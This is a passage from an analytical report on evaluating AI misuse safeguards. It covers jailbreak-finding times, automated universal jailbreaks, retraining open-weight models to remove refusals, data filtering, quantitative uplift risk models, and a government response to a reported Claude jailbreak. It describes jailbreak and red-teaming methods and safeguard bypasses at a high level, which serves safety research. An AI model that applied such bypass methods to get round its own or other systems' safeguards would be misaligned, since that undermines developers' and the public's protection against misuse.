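A *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of blocked requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new method for each one. AISI measures how long its experts take to find one that gets a high rate of compliance. It compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for the first system, because a publicly known method worked, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new method. AISI describes this as a 40-fold difference in effort.

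The comparison is good evidence that developers can make jailbreaking much harder. It doesn't establish a rate of progress, since it covers only two systems and much of the difference could come from whether the developer had blocked an attack that was already public. AISI also found that progress was uneven, since basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* reports that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours on one model. AISI reports that jailbreaks for other kinds of misuse are often much easier on the same model.

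AISI attributes the improvements mainly to companies' investment in defences. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a general science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Biological misuse may also be easier to guard against because some dangerous requests have few harmless uses, so developers can block them without inconveniencing many people.

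By October 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This is much worse for developers than CAISI's finding that public jailbreaks made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. An expert who develops a new jailbreak may get much better answers than someone who copies an old one.

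The hours an expert spends finding a jailbreak don't show how long someone else would need to use it. If the expert who spent seven hours published the method, a novice might be able to copy it in minutes until the developer blocked it. The damage would then depend on how quickly the developer noticed. The figure also leaves out the risk of losing an account, which could delay a real attacker more than it delays an official tester.

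Automation has made expert hours a less complete measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The strongest defences could still be broken, and attackers could use computing power in place of some expert time. Evaluators now need to report how much computation an attack used as well as how long people worked on it.

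Developers automate the search too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, to look for universal jailbreaks. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, fixes the weakness and tests again. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those for earlier models, though that figure doesn't show how much of the blocked activity was malicious. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of legitimate users, and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

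OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share Astra didn't refuse was about a fifth of Sol's. That is a substantial improvement, but OpenAI chose the jailbreaks, and the refusal rate isn't comparable with AISI's results, which are measured in hours. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of avoiding a refusal, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of avoiding at least one. The real chance could be lower if the same few jailbreaks account for all the successes and the attacker doesn't know them, or if OpenAI suspends the account after the first few failures.

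Astra's remaining failures matter more than a weaker model's would, because OpenAI now rates Astra as Critical for hacking, and the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders. Developers should therefore require a lower jailbreak success rate as their models become more capable.

### Deciding what the safeguards must do

AISI published a five-step process for evaluating safeguards in February 2025. It recommends that developers:

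1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what assumptions they rely on.
2. List the safeguards they plan to use.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, for example from red-teaming, fixed sets of questions and automated attacks.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

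Much of the uncertainty about GLM-5.2 arises because CAISI's assessment lacks the first step, a statement from Z.ai of what the model must refuse. Readers therefore have to choose their own standard. If the model was required to refuse openly criminal requests, the test of 30 malicious requests went fairly well, but if it was required to withhold working browser exploits from anonymous users, all ten exploit tasks were failures.

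AISI wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or check the developer's. It also suggests sharing the final justification with them for criticism and publishing a version without sensitive details. Outside checks would help most with figures such as OpenAI's 91.5%, because an outsider could see whether the jailbreaks were difficult and whether the company had trained the model on similar ones. The *BioTIER* reruns show why the fourth step matters, since two of the four models had become noticeably less cautious within weeks.

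The process sets no minimum score, so two developers could follow it and accept very different risks. In June 2026, GovAI wrote that there was still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work. It wants developers to publish results on shared benchmarks, including how often the model refuses harmless questions, how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs once they do. It also outlines "safeguard levels" that would indicate which kinds of attacker a product can withstand. To assign a level, evaluators would have to test account controls and monitoring after release, which most current evaluations leave out.

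## What changes when anyone can download the model?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, watch accounts for abuse, block new jailbreaks and withdraw the model. It can't do any of this when someone downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computers. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but the user can retrain it until it stops refusing. AISI points out that publishing weights is irreversible, because people can keep copying and sharing them.

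This is why CAISI calls its prompt-based safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on misuse. The results apply only to people who use the model as released, not to those who alter it. Novices don't need the skill to alter it themselves, because others can share altered versions. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

The same reasoning applies to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic post, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but even if the techniques had never worked on GLM-5.3, its safeguards would have given little protection against someone who retrained the model.

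What people can make an open-weight model do is nearly the same as what it can do, so a capability test with refusals removed largely measures both. Attackers still need some skill and hardware, though the hardware can be modest. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the company's two open-weight models fits on a single specialised chip, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Companies that host open models can add their own filters, but attackers can avoid those companies.

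### How far behind are open-weight models?

As long as the most capable models are all closed, their developers' safeguards give defenders time to prepare. In July 2026 AISI estimated how much time they give by running the same hacking tests on open and closed models. It matched each open model with the closed models that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. The tests were its cyber ranges and 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

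| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates that open models lag the best closed models by 4 to 7 months overall, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In separate tests, CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was near that of Opus 4.6. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in May, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can.

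The headline estimate of the lag doesn't cover DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on The Last Ones, a cyber range where it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking. AISI treats cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than short tasks. But they resemble real attacks more closely, so the longer lag may better indicate how soon an open model could run a whole attack. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to poor reliability over long operations than to a lack of security knowledge.

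AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The token limit doesn't seem to have affected the comparison, since the open models matched the same closed ones when AISI used all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens. Refusals also had little effect, because DeepSeek V4 Pro declined tasks only occasionally and retrying a few times was enough to get past this.

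Open models are also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one Opus attempt, though the extra attempts would achieve little if the model kept getting stuck at the same step.

Most of this evidence is about hacking. For biology, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

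### GLM-5.3 and the moving frontier

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it as the best open-weight model on a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI, at about the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so this result doesn't show that the gap has widened since AISI's analysis.

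Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with the closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without human help. Both assessments could be right, since a model can be better at writing exploits than at the rest of an attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model.

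Epoch AI has also tested GLM-5.3 on current software. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six recent releases of Firefox. About $1,000 of computing was enough to build an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page.

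Closed models have meanwhile moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route through it. With their hacking safeguards off, the two Astra models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open models took six or seven months to match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, anyone could download that ability by March or April 2027. This is a rough guess, because AISI warned in July that the lag it had measured could not predict whether open models would repeat the largest recent jumps by closed ones.

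### Testing the worst case before release

A release is permanent, so a developer needs to know beforehand what a capable attacker could turn the model into. Developers of earlier open models had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, but those results describe only the versions they released. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI used its retrained version to assess whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High threshold and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

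To answer the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. In biology, gpt-oss beat a refusal-free o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. The two scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. In hacking, gpt-oss did no better than o3 on any test, and neither model succeeded on any simulated network without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss fell short of High in both areas.

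That conclusion depends partly on whether OpenAI rated o3 correctly. The margin in biology may also have been small, because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

To answer the second question, the researchers compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese developers. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but on most tests at least one existing model came close. On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss scored about three to five points more than DeepSeek R1. OpenAI hadn't retrained the other models, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI decided the added risk was small and released the weights.

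Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the model's limit. Their training sets were small, their agent software was simple, and they didn't restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker in 2027 could also apply better methods to the same weights, so the test can't establish a permanent limit. The researchers advise developers of open models to consider total as well as marginal risk, since small increases can add up.

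The published government tests of later models were less demanding. UK AISI and CAISI did not report retraining Kimi K3 in their limited tests, and they found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They published the results four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed.

CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the weights were released, and Z.ai had published no hacking or safeguard results of its own. Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, which it first gave only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about five weeks after the model was announced.

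### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Retraining that removes a model's refusals can give users access to the dangerous knowledge still in its weights. Instead of relying on refusals, a developer can try to keep the model from learning that knowledge. OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related material in gpt-oss's early training data. This seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI trained without this reduction.

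In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data much more thoroughly. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A program searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they removed every document the program flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. In another version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

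The filtered models had no noticeable loss of general ability. On questions about biology relevant to weapons, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could see all the answers together, perhaps because multiple-choice questions contain clues. For example, always choosing the longest answer on the original test scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four answers.

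The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas attackers could undo earlier defences within several hundred steps. Even retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly weakened one of those earlier defences, but gave the filtered models no new knowledge of dangerous biology.

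O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and an attacker who could do that could probably continue for longer. They expect getting good training material to be the harder part. The research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

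Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied documents. A person who already has the right documents needs the model less, though a novice might still want help understanding them.

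The experiment used small models and tested their factual knowledge, not their ability to plan laboratory work or act as agents. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Filtering therefore seems less promising for preventing hacking, which relies heavily on general programming skills that developers want their models to have.

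### Should developers publish the weights?

Open models have substantial benefits. A hospital or company can run one privately without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can study and alter the weights directly, which some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires. The experiments on filtering also used open models, and O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study what filtering does.

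Defenders benefit too, because they can search their own code for flaws cheaply and without a vendor's approval. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) relays Z.ai's report that the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Closed models can also provide much of this benefit. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Smaller organisations without such access have more to gain from open weights.

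In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier argument that people had exaggerated the danger. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert had seen little public evidence that much had changed, and thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked. A wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks followed in October. Lambert is now more nervous but still largely holds the original view, noting that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, an attacker would also have to get people to visit a malicious page.

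A month with few reported intrusions is weak evidence that a release was safe, because victims may take months to notice an intrusion or may never report it. The October disclosures are also weak evidence that open models caused harm, because people often disclose flaws that defenders have found, and closed models can find them too.

The strongest argument for caution is that a developer can publish weights later but can't take them back. Waiting is most useful when defenders can use the time. Against hacking, they can find and fix flaws with a closed model before an equally capable open model arrives, so a delay of a few months could prevent real harm. In biology, vaccines and other defences usually take much longer to prepare than software fixes, so a short delay would achieve less. A developer that wants to publish a model with strong biological abilities therefore has more reason to filter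 its training data, even though filtering is imperfect.

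## How are the two kinds of result combined into an estimate of risk?

A developer can argue that a model can't help attackers enough to matter, or that it can, but its safeguards keep attackers from getting that help. OpenAI made the first argument before it published gpt-oss, because even a retrained version of the model fell short of OpenAI's High threshold. It can't make that argument for GPT-6 Astra, so the case for Astra depends on safeguards.

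An inability argument requires a threat model that specifies what help would matter, and evidence that the model, with its refusals removed, fails to give that help even when evaluators do all they can to draw out its best performance. The argument still holds if someone steals the weights or finds a jailbreak. But it can fail if better tools or further training improve the model after release, or if there is a route to harm that nobody tested. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that barely fails at every part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills from material in the prompt.

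A safeguards argument needs evidence that an attack would take more time, money or skill than attackers are likely to put in, and that this will remain true after release. A single universal jailbreak can suddenly invalidate the argument. Developers also can't assume that a jailbreak will make a model's answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable Claude model tested lost very little ability under nearly all the attacks.

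### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by researchers at AISI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere, works through how an imaginary developer could argue that its safeguards keep the expected harm its model adds each year below a chosen amount. Without safeguards, the model could help novices cause large-scale harm in one particular way. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt.

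The developer starts by measuring how much work the safeguards create. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would plausibly make, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the model's answer would be without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent.

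Red-teamers keep their accounts during this test, but every ban they would have received adds time to their score. A separate team tries to get new accounts to estimate how much time a ban should add. To make sure the red-teamers are at least as good as real novices, the developer hires people who have a record of getting past safeguards and own no shares in the company, pays them for each success, and lets them start with the easiest requests. They can also buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could.

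The developer then puts the results into an *uplift model*, which estimates how much harm the AI model adds. Experts estimate three things: *a*, the number of attempts per year; *D*, the average damage from a success; and *f*(*t*), how the time people are willing to spend varies among them. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, the expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

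The integral averages the chance of success over people who give up early and people who persist. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with the safeguarded model, then subtracts. (The paper's printed formula for a world without the model uses the success curve for a model with no safeguards, which seems to be a slip, since its definitions call for the curve without AI.)

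To get the success curve for the safeguarded model, the developer takes the curve for the unprotected one and adds the time people lose to the safeguards:

*p*<sub>safeguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is how many a novice would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time needed to get *r* requests answered. In this model, safeguards reduce risk by using up attackers' time. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers to reach a given chance of success and would make five requests a day. Without safeguards, that takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, it takes 60, and a novice who gives up after 30 days never reaches that chance of success.

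### The assumptions behind it

The uplift model makes six assumptions:

- No attempt shorter than two weeks succeeds.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The AI model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
- They aim for a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

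The researchers acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but think a developer can make each one conservative by choosing inputs that overstate the risk. The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed seems the most doubtful, because people who would never otherwise have tried an attack might try one if a model makes it look feasible. A cautious developer would have to include those people in *a*, but would have almost no data on how many there are.

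The developer also commits to test before release and deploy only if the estimated risk is below the limit, to keep red-teaming afterwards, and to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, the researchers simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example inputs, risk took three months to cross the limit, because a novice who gets the jailbreak would still need a long time to complete the project.

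A month would be far too slow for many cyberattacks. A human expert would need only about 20 hours to attack AISI's simulated company network. The paper leaves fast-moving threats as an open problem. Its argument also covers only novices and assumes that no outsider is both willing and able to remove the safeguards. That assumption is hard to make for a leading model in 2026, because a state could want the weights for many reasons, and stealing them would bypass most of the safeguards.

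### An invented example

A simpler calculation shows how capability and safeguards combine. Suppose attempts at some attack succeed 1% of the time without the model and 5% of the time with its unrestricted help. Let *g* be the share of actors who get past the safeguards, and assume the others do as well as they would have without the model. The overall success rate is

(1 − *g*) × 1% + *g* × 5% = 1% + *g* × 4%

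If the safeguards block 90% of actors, *g* is 0.1 and the overall rate is 1.4%. If a bypass spreads and 60% get through, the overall rate is 3.4%. The model's contribution increases sixfold, from 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points, although the model is no more capable.

| Invented case | Overall success rate | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of actors get through | 1.4% | 0.4 points |
| A bypass spreads and 60% get through | 3.4% | 2.4 points |
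| 10% get through, but unrestricted help gives 10% success instead of 5% | 1.9% | 0.9 points |
| 10% get through, but success without the model is 2% instead of 1% | 2.3% | 0.3 points |

The added risk is *g* multiplied by the gain from unrestricted help. An inability argument is meant to show that the gain is close to zero, and a safeguards argument is meant to show that *g* is close to zero. For an open-weight model, *g* is already close to 1 for anyone who can run an altered copy, so the added risk depends almost entirely on the gain.

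Doubling either number doubles the added risk, so the number that could change most matters most. For a closed model that is already on sale, this is usually *g*, because a published jailbreak can raise it in a day, while better tools tend to raise the gain over months. How quickly the developer responds therefore matters a great deal. If attempts are short and evenly spread, a bypass that lasts one month raises the year's average success rate only to about 1.6%, compared with 3.4% if it lasts all year.

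The number of attempts can matter as much as whether the safeguards work. At 50 attempts a year, the 1.4% success rate while the safeguards work means 0.7 expected successes, and the 3.4% rate after a bypass means 1.7. If the model attracted another 50 attempts while its safeguards kept working, the expected number would rise to 1.4, nearly as many as after the bypass. The example treats all actors as alike, but those who get past the safeguards may be the most skilled. Turning away 90% of actors would then remove less than 90% of the added risk.

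### Published estimates for hacking

SaferAI has led the most detailed public attempt to estimate such numbers for hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. It then estimates how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty.

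Nine of the 43 specialists approached took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave estimates, discussed them and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the estimates by simulating five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked those estimates for implausible values.

In the models, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and decreased them in the other two. The decreases arose partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that part of the decrease also came from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

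The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

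Multiplying estimates together makes such gaps much larger. If one group's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage are each 70% lower than another's, its estimate of total harm is 97% lower (0.3<sup>3</sup> = 0.027). In the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts' estimates of the increase in risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

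These figures assume that attackers have full use of the model. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access (*g* in the invented example). They left this factor out because determined attackers could already get most of what they wanted through jailbreaks.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) do include such a multiplier in their proposal, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They set it at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service and lower when only vetted users have access. It can be higher than 1 for open weights, because people can copy and alter them. They chose the values as illustrations and say this part of their model has the weakest evidence. They would like to replace the values with audited measurements of how well safeguards work.

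Even the current cost of cybercrime, the starting point for the estimate, is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimate it at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but the FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. A developer that started from reported losses would estimate about a thirtieth as much harm.

### Published estimates for biology

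Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological misuse too limited to support a number that companies could be held to, but others have published estimates, with wide ranges. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considered individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. The model's six inputs are how many people have a given level of education, what share of them could make a virus, how many the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die.

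Righetti then asked what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning. The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The probability of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti thinks the newly able people, most of whom have no doctorate in laboratory biology, are much less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if nobody adds safeguards or other protections. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates.

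The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities, and again if governments and companies took precautions.

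| Who estimated | Scenario | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Before AI gives this help | 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) |
| Righetti | With AI help in the laboratory and in planning | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers | Before AI gives this help | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Righetti's reviewers | With the same AI help | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Specialists surveyed by the institute | No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
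| The same specialists | AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| The same specialists | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same specialists | As above, with precautions | 0.4% |

The specialists' last two answers combine capability with safeguards. The specialists expected precautions to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But those precautions included measures against jailbreaks and a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, so the figures don't show how much the model's safeguards alone would reduce the risk.

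The median estimates are fairly close, which could make them look more reliable than they are. The institute helped run Righetti's review as well as its own survey, so the two are not fully independent. Individual estimates also vary far more than the medians do. In a later survey of 77 people about a similar outbreak in 2028, a quarter put the chance at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

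### A profile instead of a number

A regulator who distrusts these estimates could compare models' test results without converting them into expected harm. In *FUSE*, Jin and colleagues describe misuse as three steps, in which the attacker finds out what information the model contains, bypasses its defences, and gets an answer good enough to act on. They assume the attacker has some general science education, no expertise in the field, and access only to the commercial product.

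They report a separate result for each link and don't add them up, because the results are in different units. They report two numbers for the last link, how often the model avoids giving harmful content and how dangerous its answers are when it doesn't. Both are necessary. A model that complies with 10% of requests and gives answers rated 80 out of 100 has the same average as one that complies with 40% and gives answers rated 20, but an attacker who can keep asking would much prefer the first model.

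The profile also shows changes that a single score could hide. Across 41 months of releases, hazardous knowledge rose in every family of models, but defences improved in only some, and the answers that got through did not become less dangerous.

A profile requires no guess about how many attackers exist, and it makes comparison simple when one model is worse than another on every measure. But if one model knows more and the other is easier to jailbreak, a regulator still has to decide which matters more, and that decision depends on the same unknowns as the risk models. *FUSE* also leaves out laboratory work and everything else that comes between a model's answer and an attack.

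### Are the numbers only guesses?

The main objection to quantitative risk models is that they present guesses as precise numbers. Nobody has counted the people who would try to start an epidemic if they could, so the estimate multiplies a guess at that number by five other guesses. People in a meeting may then trust a published figure such as 1.0% more than they should. The example safety case acknowledges this problem by calling its own uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

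Supporters reply that people can check and revise a stated guess, and there is some evidence that this works. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the 77 people in the later survey to predict the result of the laboratory trial with novices. Most overestimated how many novices with AI models would succeed. The median virologist predicted 40% and the median superforecaster 16%, but only 5.2% succeeded.

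Sixty-five of the respondents gave new estimates after seeing the result. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 didn't change it and 9 raised it. They also said what they would estimate if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median was 0.7%. If a trial does find this, evaluators can check whether the respondents change their estimates as they said they would, which they couldn't do with a statement that AI might provide "meaningful uplift".

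Specialists have also been wrong in the other direction. Most of those in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. The specialists had estimated that this would raise the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, but months later the median estimate in Parry and colleagues' first survey was still 0.3%. The groups and questions differed somewhat, so this doesn't prove inconsistency, but it suggests that people may not revise their estimates as much as they say they will.

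The reply is much weaker for the final probability than for the inputs. Evaluators can measure how often novices succeed or how long a jailbreak takes to find, but they can't learn much from waiting for an epidemic. Even if the true risk were 3% a year, ten times the median estimate, the chance of seeing no such epidemic in ten years would be about 74%. Estimates for hacking are easier to check because attacks happen constantly, although Murray and colleagues point out that victims often don't disclose them and that failed attacks leave few public records.

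*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. This shows that a regulator can work with such estimates, but engineers have long records of how often valves and pumps fail, and no comparable records exist for people who want to misuse AI.

The objection is therefore strongest when a developer uses the numbers to show that total risk is below a fixed limit. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%, so if the limit were 1%, the risk model could not show whether the risk was above or below it. Replacing every input with a cautious value would avoid false reassurance, but it could also make nearly every capable AI model look unacceptable.

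The numbers are more useful for choosing between options, because some of the worst guesses cancel out. In the invented example, the bypass makes the model's contribution six times as large whether there are five attempts a year or 5,000, and whether a success costs $1 million or $1 billion, as long as the bypass doesn't change either number. A developer can therefore learn that stopping a bypass from spreading would prevent more harm than a small reduction in capability, even when it has little idea how much harm that is in either case.

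## What happened when a government acted on a reported jailbreak?

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on it because of a reported jailbreak. The controls also covered Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public but limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Officials feared that anyone who got past Fable's safeguards would have Mythos's hacking ability. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had produced nothing that other public models couldn't also produce.

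### From launch to withdrawal and back

The main dates are undisputed. Fable launched on Tuesday 9 June, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported it the same day. Most of what is known about the next three days comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials to share a report that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

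On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. The letter imposing controls arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

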